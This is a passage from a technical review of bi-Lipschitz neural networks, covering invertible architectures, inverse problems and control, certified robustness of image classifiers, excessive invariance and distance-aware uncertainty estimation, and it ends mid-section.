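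These networks can provably approximate any gradient map that satisfies the chosen bounds and is strongly monotone, as the gradients of strongly convex functions are. But many bi-Lipschitz maps are not gradients. For example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees preserves all distances, but it is not the gradient of any function, because the Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric and the rotation's is not. Combining several such networks with other layers removes the restriction, but the bounds then multiply again.

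### Monotone layers and rotations

BiLipNet, the architecture of Wang and colleagues, includes rotations from the start. It alternates orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances, with strongly monotone layers, which satisfy

⟨f(x) − f(x'), x − x'⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x'‖²

but need not be gradients. A strongly monotone layer always turns the difference between two inputs by less than 90 degrees. The orthogonal matrices between the layers make larger turns possible.

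Each monotone layer is a deep network in its own right. It computes f(x) = μx + H(x), where every hidden layer of H receives the input x as well as the previous hidden layer, and also contributes directly to the output:

zₖ = φ(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + Uₖx + bₖ), H(x) = Y₁z₁ + … + Y_L z_L + b.

Let z be all the hidden layers stacked into one vector, and let W, U and Y be the correspondingly combined matrices. Wang and colleagues require a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that

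Y = UᵀΛ and 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ⪰ (2/γ)YᵀY, with γ = ν − μ.

Here A ⪰ B means that vᵀAv ≥ vᵀBv for every vector v.

To see why this gives both bounds, take two inputs and write Δ for the difference that each quantity shows between them. The slope of φ between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so a neuron with sum s and output z satisfies Δz(Δs − Δz) ≥ 0. Weighting these inequalities by the entries of Λ, adding them up and substituting Δs = WΔz + UΔx gives

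ΔzᵀΛUΔx ≥ Δzᵀ(Λ − ΛW)Δz ≥ (1/γ)‖YΔz‖².

Because Y = UᵀΛ, the left side is ⟨YΔz, Δx⟩, and YΔz is the change in H. So

⟨ΔH, Δx⟩ ≥ (1/γ)‖ΔH‖².

H therefore stretches distances by at most γ, and when the input changes, the change in H never points against the change in μx. Adding μx to H gives a layer with a lower constant of at least μ and an upper constant of at most μ + γ = ν. Slope limits alone can't give an ordinary ReLU network a positive lower bound. Here the μx term provides one, and the conditions on the weights keep H from cancelling that term.

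Ordinary training would quickly violate these conditions. Wang and colleagues instead train unconstrained parameters and use formulas to convert them into weights that always satisfy the conditions. These formulas can produce every layer that meets the conditions. They mainly use the Cayley transform, which in its simplest form turns any matrix Z with Zᵀ = −Z into the orthogonal matrix (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z). The layers have about 1.5 times as many parameters as spectrally normalised ones of the same size.

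The bounds for the whole network are still products of the layers' bounds, but the network has only a few large layers. With two monotone layers, for example, guaranteeing a μ of 0.1 for the network requires a μ of only about 0.32 from each. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi object that multiplying even a few layers' bounds can loosen the result, and that nobody has proved which functions BiLipNet can approximate. In their experiment with the jump, BiLipNet reached 98.0% of an upper bound of 5, but only 58.9% of a bound of 10 and 6.8% of a bound of 50.

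BiLipNet fits data much better than spectrally normalised residual blocks under the same bounds. Wang and colleagues tested both in a CIFAR-10 image classifier that also estimates its own uncertainty. When each group of layers had a distortion bound of 18.6, accuracy was 84.5% with BiLipNet and 62.7% with residual blocks. Relaxing the bound to 2.3 million raised accuracy with residual blocks only to 76.7%. Neither version used batch normalisation, a common training aid that can break the bounds, inside these layers.

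Inverting BiLipNet means inverting its layers in reverse order. An orthogonal matrix only needs transposing, but a monotone layer requires an iterative method. To solve f(x) = y, the simplest method repeatedly replaces x with x − a(f(x) − y). With a = μ/ν², each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − μ²/ν². This guarantees a millionfold reduction of the error after about 680 steps for a layer with a distortion of 5, and after about 69,000 steps for a distortion of 50.

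Wang and colleagues use a faster method, three-operator splitting, which treats the equation for the hidden vector z as a sum of three parts and handles each with as little computation as possible. It solves the connections between successive hidden layers one layer at a time and applies the nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The inverse also has a matrix that links all the hidden layers, and the method only multiplies by it. In tests with distortions of 5 and 50, this method converged much faster than the simple iteration.

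### A penalty instead of a guarantee

Adding a penalty to a network's training is easier than changing its architecture. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder with Injectivity Guarantee*, use penalties to train autoencoders, which compress data with an encoder and reconstruct it with a decoder. If the encoder gives two distant data points nearly the same code, the decoder's output has to change very sharply between those codes. Zhan and colleagues argue that this traps training in poor solutions.

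An encoder is (δ, ε)-separated if any two data points whose distance d along the data surface is at least δ have codes more than εd apart. A continuous encoder on a compact (closed and bounded) surface is injective exactly when, for every δ > 0, it is (δ, ε)-separated for some ε > 0.

This condition doesn't imply a positive μ. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function x³ satisfies it even though its μ is 0, because the required ε can go to zero as δ does.

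Training also can't check the condition for every pair of points. It penalises sampled pairs that violate the condition for a chosen ε, and pairs whose codes are further apart than the points themselves. Another penalty pushes the singular values of the decoder's Jacobian to stay between 1/κ and κ at sampled points, for a chosen κ ≥ 1. A low penalty on the samples doesn't rule out collisions elsewhere.

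With stronger assumptions, checking samples does exclude some collisions. Suppose the encoder never increases any distance, every data point lies within r of a sample, and all pairs of samples pass the test. If two points are d apart, their nearest samples are at least d − 2r apart, and the codes of those samples are more than ε(d − 2r) apart. The points' own codes are within r of these, so the points can't collide if

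d ≥ 2r(1 + 1/ε).

For r = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, this excludes collisions between points more than about 0.87 apart. Closer points could still collide.

Allowing some distortion also reduces the number of dimensions needed. Guaranteeing a smooth embedding that preserves all distances along a 10-dimensional surface takes at least 55 dimensions, but Zhan and colleagues prove that some bi-Lipschitz embedding exists in at most 20. Their theorem doesn't give the amount of distortion this requires.

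They compared their autoencoder with nine others on data sets including the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, with a strip cut out. On this data set, their autoencoder had a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.00009, compared with 0.0021 for the best competitor and 0.041 for an ordinary autoencoder. Its codes preserved 96% of each point's nearest neighbours on average, compared with 90% and 52% for those two.

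On images of a handwritten 3 at unevenly spaced rotation angles, the method did worse than a competitor that imitates a classical embedding. It preserved 87% of neighbours, compared with the competitor's 91%, and had a higher reconstruction error. Training on the Swiss roll took 171 seconds, 35 more than for an ordinary autoencoder. Larger data sets are harder because the method needs the distance between every pair of points, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points.

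### Finding the input that gives a wanted output

Suppose g is a bi-Lipschitz model with n inputs and n outputs, and an operator wants the output y. Exactly one input produces y, because such a map is a bijection. The operator can find that input by minimizing ½‖g(x) − y‖², which has only one local minimum because g is bi-Lipschitz. With an ordinary network, this function can have many local minima where a search gets stuck.

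Subtracting y from g doesn't change μ or ν, so it is enough to consider

f(x) = ½‖g(x)‖².

Its minimum is zero, which it reaches only at x* = g⁻¹(0). For a differentiable g, the gradient of f is J(x)ᵀg(x), where J is the Jacobian of g. All singular values of J are at least μ, so

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ ½μ²‖g(x)‖² = μ²(f(x) − f(x*)).

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant μ². It implies that the gradient vanishes only at x*, so f has no other local minima and no flat regions, even if f isn't convex.

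Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step against the gradient. If ∇f has upper Lipschitz constant L, a step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). By the inequality above, each such step multiplies f by at most 1 − μ²/L. With μ = 0.1 and L = 4, halving f takes at most about 277 steps.

A finite L may not exist on the whole space. For g(x) = 2x + sin x, which has μ = 1 and ν = 3, the slope of ∇f is unbounded. If g is smooth, gradient descent still works with a small enough step, because f never rises above its starting value and x therefore stays in a bounded region where L is finite. But L is usually hard to estimate, so Wang and colleagues compute g⁻¹(0) directly with their splitting method.

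They call ½‖g(x)‖² + c a PLNet if g is a BiLipNet and c a learned number, and use it to learn an unknown cost function from examples. A standard test case is the Rosenbrock function,

(x₁ − 1)²/200 + (x₂ − x₁²)²/2,

which has a long curved valley with its lowest point at (1, 1). It suits PLNet well, because it equals ½‖g‖² for the bijection

g(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ − 1)/10, x₂ − x₁²),

which is bi-Lipschitz on any bounded region. In the experiments, an ordinary network fitted the function accurately but had many local minima along the valley. An input convex network had a single minimum but large errors, because a convex function can't have a curved valley. PLNet followed the valley and had a single minimum.

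Wang and colleagues also trained PLNet on a 20-dimensional version, using 10,000 random points with costs between 0.475 and 6.532. The true cost at the learned cost's minimum was 0.041, which is less than a tenth of the lowest cost in the training data but above the true minimum of 0. The computed minimum is exact for the learned cost, so the difference comes from errors in the model.

### When the real system differs from the model

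Suppose the real system h differs from the model g by at most η at the inputs that matter. If the operator picks the input x̂ with g(x̂) = y, the real output h(x̂) is within η of the target. This bound doesn't involve μ. But if x is an input for which the real system produces exactly y, then g(x) and g(x̂) are at most η apart, so

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ η/μ.

A larger μ therefore helps to recover the right input, but the accuracy of the output depends on how well the model fits, and requiring a larger μ can make the fit worse. If x̂ lies far from the training data, η may be much larger than expected.

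*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* illustrates this conflict with systems whose outputs depend on earlier inputs. BiLipREN is a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each time step to the next. Like BiLipNet, it consists of monotone and orthogonal layers. The constants μ and ν relate whole sequences of inputs to whole sequences of outputs. BiLipREN's inverse is another recurrent network, which reconstructs the inputs as the outputs arrive. The effect of a wrong starting state fades exponentially.

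The researchers trained BiLipREN on a simulated chain of four carts connected by springs and dampers. The input was a force on the first cart, and the output was a noisy measurement of the last cart's position. Lowering the chosen μ from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the error in predicted outputs from 30% to 18% of the size of the signal, but it made the inverse more sensitive to disturbances in the outputs. Without a disturbance, the error in the recovered inputs was about 40% for both values of μ, because the model, and therefore its inverse, only approximates the behavior of the carts. When the researchers disturbed the outputs by up to 0.05 per time step in the most harmful way they could find, the error was 41% for μ = 0.5 and 61% for μ = 0.01.

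Feedback can correct model errors if the operator can measure the real output and try again. After trying the input xₖ, the operator shifts the target by the observed model error and chooses the next input so that

g(xₖ₊₁) = y − (h(xₖ) − g(xₖ)).

If the inputs settle at some x, then h(x) = y, although g is still wrong. Let γ be the upper Lipschitz constant of the model error h − g. Then g(xₖ₊₁) and g(xₖ) differ by at most γ‖xₖ − xₖ₋₁‖, so

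‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖ ≤ (γ/μ)‖xₖ − xₖ₋₁‖.

The inputs therefore settle whenever γ < μ, so the model can be wrong by a large constant amount as long as its error changes slowly with the input.

Internal model control, a classical method in the process industries, applies this idea continuously to systems that change over time. A filter with upper Lipschitz constant ω sets how quickly the system should respond. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* proves that the controlled system is stable if γω < μ.

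A one-step delay preserves all distances between sequences, so it has μ = ν = 1, but no inverse can recover an input before it has affected the output. The paper's controller therefore learns the delay in a separate linear layer and inverts only the rest of the model.

The researchers tested the controller on a simulation of four connected water tanks in which the pumps take effect after 125 seconds. The controller had to keep two water levels at changing targets.

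| Chosen μ | Error in controlled levels | Error in predicted levels | Estimated γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.274 | 0.179 |
| 1.0 | 0.060 | 0.867 | 0.577 |

Control was best with μ = 0.5, although that model's prediction error was six times that of the most accurate model. With a very small μ, the pumps reacted strongly to measurement noise, and with μ = 1 the water levels overshot their targets. The stability condition held for every model except the one with μ = 0.01. That model was still stable, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The values of γ are the largest ratios found in random tests and may be too low, so they don't prove stability.

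Another experiment used BiLipREN in place of BiLipNet in a learned cost function. The task was to steer a vehicle around obstacles in 55 time steps. The researchers trained several models on 25,000 sample routes, and the best of these routes had a cost of 1,863. BiLipREN's single minimum gave a route with a true cost of 1,672. Gradient descent with an LSTM, a common recurrent network, gave costs between 1,868 and 4,758 from 60 starting points. The conventional solver IPOPT, which had access to the true system and costs, found routes costing between 1,618 and 5,837, depending on where it started.

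BiLipREN achieved this even though its fitting error was 13 times the LSTM's. Having a single minimum seems to have helped more than fitting the data closely, but no theorem guarantees that the minimum of a poorly fitted model is a good route. The paper states the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality for this model with the constant μ, but the derivation gives μ², so the guaranteed constant for the chosen μ = 0.1 is 0.01.

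### Several valid solutions

Many control problems have more than one solution. For example, a robot arm with two one-metre links in a plane can usually reach the same point with its elbow bent either way. Joint angles of (0°, 90°) and (90°, −90°) both put the hand at (1, 1). A bi-Lipschitz model has to give these two pairs of angles different outputs.

As with the sine function, a model with a chosen μ can't closely fit a map that sends distant inputs to the same output. If two such inputs are L apart, the model's output for at least one of them is wrong by μL/2 or more. The two arm positions are about 3.5 radians apart, so with μ = 0.1 the model must misplace the hand by at least 17 centimetres in one of them. More training data can't reduce this minimum error. The designer has to exclude one of the solutions or train a separate model for each.

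A robot with more joints than a task requires can usually reach a given position with a continuous family of joint angles. *LOInK* trains a BiLipNet g that maps the joint angles x to a pair (y, z), where y is the position of the robot's hand or feet and z consists of extra coordinates that distinguish between the solutions for y. Training also makes the cost of each solution approximate a quadratic function of z with its minimum at z = 0. To reach a desired position y at low cost, the robot computes g⁻¹(y, 0). With μ = 0.1, the joint angles change at most ten times as fast as the desired position, so the solution changes smoothly.

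LOInK was tested on a model of Magneto, a climbing robot with 16 joints and four magnetic feet. Positioning the feet uses 12 of the 16 dimensions, leaving four for spreading the load evenly between the feet. LOInK took 5.5 milliseconds per solution on average, compared with 171 for the numerical solver IPOPT, and its average value for the objective being minimized was only about 4% higher. IPOPT placed the feet more precisely.

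Another test used a simulated soft arm 30 centimetres long, with six inputs and three outputs. The baseline was IKFlow, a normalizing flow that generates varied solutions without considering their cost.

| | LOInK | IKFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 0.44 mm | 1.42 mm |
| Largest position error | 35 mm | 44 mm |
| Average cost | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Time per solution | 2.7 ms | 4.5 ms |

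LOInK was better on every measure, but its largest error was still more than a tenth of the arm's length. The bounds on μ and ν can't prevent such errors, because they don't determine how closely the model matches the arm.

LOInK also assumes that all solutions for a given position form one connected family. The two elbow positions of the planar arm violate this assumption, because the arm can't move from one to the other while its hand stays in place. In a test with a three-joint arm, the researchers avoided the problem by restricting the joint angles to elbow-up positions. For the general case, they suggest learning one map for each connected family.

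### Keeping the exact forward model

Gonoskov (2026), in *Twincher*, uses a learned bijection to guide the search for an input but leaves the accuracy to an exact simulator. The aim is to find parameters p, such as the position of an object, from an observation y = f(p), where f is a simulator that one can run forwards but not backwards. Twincher learns a function r that reduces an observation to as many numbers as there are parameters, so that the combined map r(f(p)) is a bijection. It then solves

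r(f(p)) = r(y)

by Newton's method, running the simulator again at each step. If y = f(p*), injectivity implies that the only solution is p*, so an imprecise r doesn't make the answer imprecise.

Searching directly for the p that minimizes ‖f(p) − y‖ can fail even if f is injective. Suppose f(p) traces a spiral as p increases. For a target on one turn of the spiral, the closest point on a neighbouring turn is a local minimum, and the search can stop there. Twincher learns an r that increases steadily along the spiral, which removes these local minima.

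Twincher's layers rotate pairs of coordinates around learned centres by an angle that decreases with distance. Each layer has an exact inverse, but r keeps only a few of the final coordinates, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that r(f(p)) is a bijection. Training encourages bijectivity by keeping the Jacobian determinant positive on a region that gradually grows to cover all the parameters. Gonoskov checks the result on samples but doesn't certify it.

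In synthetic problems with two parameters and moderate difficulty, Twincher reached the limit of the computer's precision within five steps in every trial when trained on at least 8,192 simulator runs. The baseline combined a neural network's initial guess with a direct search, and its worst errors levelled off between 0.0001 and 0.01. But with only 1,024 or 2,048 training runs, about 60% of Twincher's trials failed, with larger errors than the baseline's.

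Gonoskov also used Twincher to locate two kinds of industrial object, a cylinder and a pipe connector, in depth images. In simulated images without noise, it found the correct position in every case, while a direct search from the same starting point succeeded for 70% of the cylinder views and 61% of the connector views. In real images of 239 objects, 80% of the solutions agreed with the sensor data when Twincher received each object's full outline, including hidden parts, and 67% agreed when it received only the visible outline.

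Twincher also has difficulty with problems that have more than one solution. The cylinder looks the same after a rotation about its axis, so Gonoskov removed that angle from the parameters. Covering the remaining views took two separately trained maps for the cylinder and six for the connector, and the program keeps the solution that best fits the image. The experiments also involve at most four unknown parameters, far fewer than Magneto's 16 joints.

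Twincher requires a simulator that is accurate and fast enough to run repeatedly, and any mismatch between the simulator and reality still affects the answer. Better coordinates also can't remove the effect of measurement noise. Gonoskov proves that small measurement errors are amplified, in the worst case, by at least 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the simulator's Jacobian at the solution. If the simulator's output hardly changes with some parameter, no choice of r makes that parameter easier to measure.

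## Robustness needs limits on both sensitivity and insensitivity

A classifier can be too sensitive or too insensitive to changes in its input. In an adversarial example, a change too small for people to notice flips the predicted class. In excessive invariance, the predicted class stays the same despite a change that alters what an image shows. A finite upper constant ν limits adversarial examples. A positive lower constant μ can protect only the classifier's features from excessive invariance, because the last step from features to answer always discards information.

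### How far an input can move before the answer changes

Suppose a network F gives each class a score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The margin M is the winner's lead over the runner-up. If the input moves by δ, the scores move by a vector of length at most ν‖δ‖. The winner's lead over any other class is a difference of two coordinates, so it shrinks by at most √2 times that length. The worst case is that one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

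‖δ‖ < M/(√2·ν).

The right side is the certified radius. For a margin M of 2, it is about 1.41 when ν = 1 and 0.14 when ν = 10. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the radius, because M and ν both grow tenfold. If we measure both input and score changes by the largest change in any coordinate, a factor of 2 replaces √2.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless ν is known. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 to the image can remove it. A network with ν = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24. Brau and colleagues also point out that a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if the classifier is wrong about a certified image, it is wrong about all the nearby images too. Researchers therefore report certified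 accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a chosen size.

The best networks of this kind keep ν at 1 in every layer and train for large margins. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare theirs with BRONet, a leading design from 2025. This table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14:

| Data set | BRONet | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
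| CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.6% | 41.2% |

Much of the improvement comes from model size. The ImageNet version of LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters, compared with BRONet's 86 million. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt about as large as BRONet reaches 71.2%. More data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

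A radius of 0.14 is small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier network. Transformers are further behind, because standard attention has no finite ν on the whole input space. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

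The main alternative is randomised smoothing, which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks alongside Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for this kind of certificate. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two classes win shares p and q of the votes, the radius is

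(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.64. Smoothing works with any classifier, but each answer takes many runs of the network, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Software errors can also make certificates wrong. For example, stopping power iteration too early underestimates ν and makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study that exploited flaws in one certification program. The program declared 98.42% of the MNIST test images (handwritten digits) robust at a radius of 1.58, but some of those images had adversarial examples within that radius.

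None of this limits insensitivity. LipNeXt's blocks combine orthogonal matrices and shifts, which preserve all distances, with a function that takes the absolute value of some coordinates. At almost every input, the singular values of a block's Jacobian are all 1. But the absolute value maps 3 and −3 to the same number, so the block's μ is 0.

### Does a positive μ prevent excessive invariance?

The argument that it does has three steps:

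1. Two images with different meanings are at least some distance d apart.
2. The network has a positive μ, so its outputs for the two images are at least μd apart.
3. Different outputs lead to different answers.

The first step is reasonable for most images, although d may be small. The second can hold for a hidden layer with enough dimensions, but not for the 1,000 scores of an ImageNet classifier. The third is false for every classifier, because there are only finitely many classes, so large sets of different features must lead to the same answer. A classifier should give the same answer when the images have the same meaning, but doing so is an error when they don't. The constant μ measures distances, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

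When a linear readout maps 3,072 features to ten scores, the features can move in at least 3,062 independent directions without changing any score. A positive μ guarantees that the features move when the image changes, but not that they move in a direction that affects the scores.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that exposes this gap. A bijective network made of coupling layers turns an image into a vector of the same length. The classifier uses one coordinate per class as that class's score and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for the standard network ResNet-18 and 24.7% for the larger ResNet-50.

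Because this network has an exact inverse, the researchers could combine the scores from one image with the ignored coordinates from another and compute the image that produces this combination. The result looked like the second image but had all 1,000 scores of the first. This worked for almost any pair of images. An approximate version of the attack, which adjusts the pixels by gradient descent, also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152, so the weakness isn't limited to invertible networks.

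The ignored coordinates contained a lot of relevant information. On MNIST, the scores gave a test error of 0.39%, while a separate classifier that saw only the ignored coordinates had an error of 0.34%.

Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because once a few features predict the class well enough on the training data, there is little reward for using the others. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. A rule that computes a point's length from its first 99 coordinates can classify random test points perfectly, since the last coordinate accounts for only 1% of the squared length on average. But changing the last coordinate alone can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the rule's answer.

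### Training the ignored coordinates to be uninformative

Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a loss called independence cross-entropy to counter this. A second classifier is trained to predict the class from the ignored coordinates, while the main network is trained to make it fail. Because the main network is bijective, it can't discard information about the class and has to move it into the scores. Another term in the loss encourages the ignored coordinates to be independent of the scores.

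They prove that the scores then keep all the information about the class even when the data change, as long as training removes all class information from the ignored coordinates, the change in the data does not put any back, and the ignored coordinates do not help to interpret the scores.

On MNIST, the second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.7% without the scores becoming less accurate. Swapping the ignored coordinates between images now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. However, random guessing among ten digits gives an error of about 90%, so the ignored coordinates still contained a good deal of information about the class, and the proof's first condition didn't hold.

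The researchers also added shortcuts to the training images. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge revealed the digit. In another, each digit had its own background texture. At test time, they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random.

| Test error | Pixel removed | Textures random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
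| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three networks had almost no errors on the training data. The new loss helped considerably, but the network trained with it still misclassified a third of the digits because of one missing pixel.

### When certified robustness causes the other failure

A classifier with a certified radius around an image gives the same answer for every image within that distance. Let r be the distance from the image to the nearest one with a different meaning. If the certified radius is larger than r, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of these two images. If it is smaller, the classifier may still change its answer after harmless changes larger than r, such as a slight shift of the whole picture.

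Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attribute this dilemma to the mismatch between simple distances and differences in meaning. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid the dilemma. But finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because it would let us label each new image correctly by its nearest labelled neighbour.

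They tested the tradeoff on MNIST, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Their program took a test digit, found the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it. One version could change each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. Another changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 of the 784 on average when it succeeded. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of original and altered images, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

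With a limit of 0.4, people's labels changed for 37% of the images altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand. Changing a few pixels changed people's labels for 55% of images. The researchers then used the images whose labels had changed to compare an undefended network with five that others had designed to resist adversarial examples. When a few pixels were changed, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time and the robust ones between 27% and 58%. For changes of up to 0.4, the undefended network agreed 51% of the time and the robust ones between 8% and 27%. The samples are small, and some of the robust networks were built to resist other kinds of change, but all five did worse than the undefended one in both tests.

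Another network had a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that changes of this size never alter the right answer.

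A limit of 0.4 is very large, and certificates for colour photographs cover much smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of length 19, far more than a certified radius of 1. Small objects take less to replace, but for most photographs, today's certificates are probably too small to force this error. A classifier can still become too invariant when its certificate doesn't force it to. On MNIST, even training against changes below 0.1 per pixel made networks more vulnerable to the altered digits than an undefended network. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

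Tramèr and colleagues also cite a result that two images with different meanings and nearly the same scores are hard to find in robust networks but easy to find in ordinary ones. The findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict. A network's answer depends only on which score is highest, so two images can have clearly different scores and still get the same answer.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

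A lower bound is more directly useful for detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier of handwritten digits will label a photograph of a car as some digit, often with high confidence. One remedy is to compare the input's features with those of the training examples. This fails if the network has mapped the car to the same features as a digit, since no later layer can then distinguish the two. Researchers call this feature collapse.

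Suppose a detector flags an input whenever its features are more than t away from those of every training example. If the feature map has a positive μ, an input at least D away from every training example has features at least μD away from theirs, so the detector flags every input more than t/μ away from all of them. It never flags an input within t/ν of a training example. With μ = 0.1, ν = 2 and t = 1, it flags everything beyond 10 and accepts everything within 0.5. Between these limits, the constants don't determine whether an input is flagged. The ratio of the limits is the distortion, 20. Unlike the argument about classification, this one works because the detector uses the distance between features directly.

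Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, describe the best-known method of this kind, SNGP. It applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers of a residual network and replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. For a single training example with features h', the uncertainty about an input with features h could be

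1 − exp(−‖h − h'‖²).

This is about 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. If the features have collapsed, it is 0 for the unfamiliar input, just as it is for the training example itself.

The method needs both spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process final layer. Liu and colleagues show this on two interlocking crescents of points, with a separate group of unfamiliar points. With spectral normalisation alone, the network kept its ordinary final layer and still made confident predictions far from the data. With the Gaussian process alone, the features collapsed and the network made confident predictions on the unfamiliar points. With both, its confidence was low away from the crescents.

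They also derive how much confidence to express. If nothing is known about unfamiliar inputs, the prediction that minimizes the worst possible loss is a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. The weight on the classifier's probabilities is the probability that the input is familiar. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives "cat" 90%, but the input has only a 20% chance of being familiar. The best prediction for "cat" is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

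DUQ, a related method that van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures the distance from an input's features to a learned centre for each class. It uses a training penalty to keep the features sensitive to the input, but Kinoshita and Toyoizumi note that the penalty does not guarantee this sensitivity.

Liu and colleagues found that SNGP consistently beat other single-network methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at calibration in tests on images and text. (A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.) Such methods are usually compared with a deep ensemble, which trains several networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP matches the ensemble's quality with little more computation than running one network takes. But it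 can't represent the uncertainty that arises when quite different networks fit the training data equally well.

### How much of this is due to μ?

Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances, but not how much it can shrink them. A layer whose weights are all zero satisfies every upper limit and gives every input the same output. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), which uses SNGP to classify lung tumours, is therefore wrong to call spectral normalisation equivalent to a bound on both sides. As *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains, SNGP's lower bound comes from its residual blocks x + g(x), for which a positive lower bound μ is guaranteed only if the Lipschitz constant of g is below 1.

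In practice, users often allow much more. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran SNGP with a spectral norm limit of 6. This limit easily allows g(x) = −x, which makes x + g(x) zero for every input. A ResNet-50 also reduces an image of 150,528 numbers to 2,048 features, so its μ on the space of all images is 0 whatever its weights are. The limit is also hard to choose, because making it strict enough to prevent collapse reduces accuracy.

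But a detector only needs to keep the unfamiliar inputs it meets away from the training data, which doesn't require a positive μ for all possible images. Spectral normalisation may help with this without guaranteeing it. The original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), notes that a limit below 1 is sufficient but not necessary. It leaves open whether the bi-Lipschitz condition is enough to explain the success of related methods. Where a guarantee matters, BiLipNet or Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's network can provide one for the layers they replace. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi report that theirs can improve on earlier methods for estimating uncertainty.

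A guaranteed μ would still be defined in terms of distance between pixels. A familiar object in an unusual position can be far from every training image, while a new kind of object against a familiar background can be close to one. Liu and colleagues therefore define their goal using a distance that reflects meaning. For sentences, this distance should depend on similarity of content, not the number of changed words. Spectral normalisation doesn't supply such a distance, but it still allows a network to learn one, because a map with a distortion of 20 can stretch the directions that matter 20 times as much as the others.

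The evidence on calibration is mixed when the data change gradually, for example when images become blurrier. Liu and colleagues report better calibration with SNGP. In 2021, however, Postels and colleagues compared several single-network methods and found that they detected unfamiliar inputs well but were poorly calibrated under such shifts. Distance alone doesn't determine how often a classifier is wrong, so a method can detect an unusual input and still assign the wrong confidence to its prediction. The equal probabilities that Liu and colleagues derive are also too cautious for some inputs. As they note, "truck" is a sensible answer when a classifier trained to recognise trucks is given a picture of a pickup truck.

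The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, from November 2026, shows how much depends on the task:

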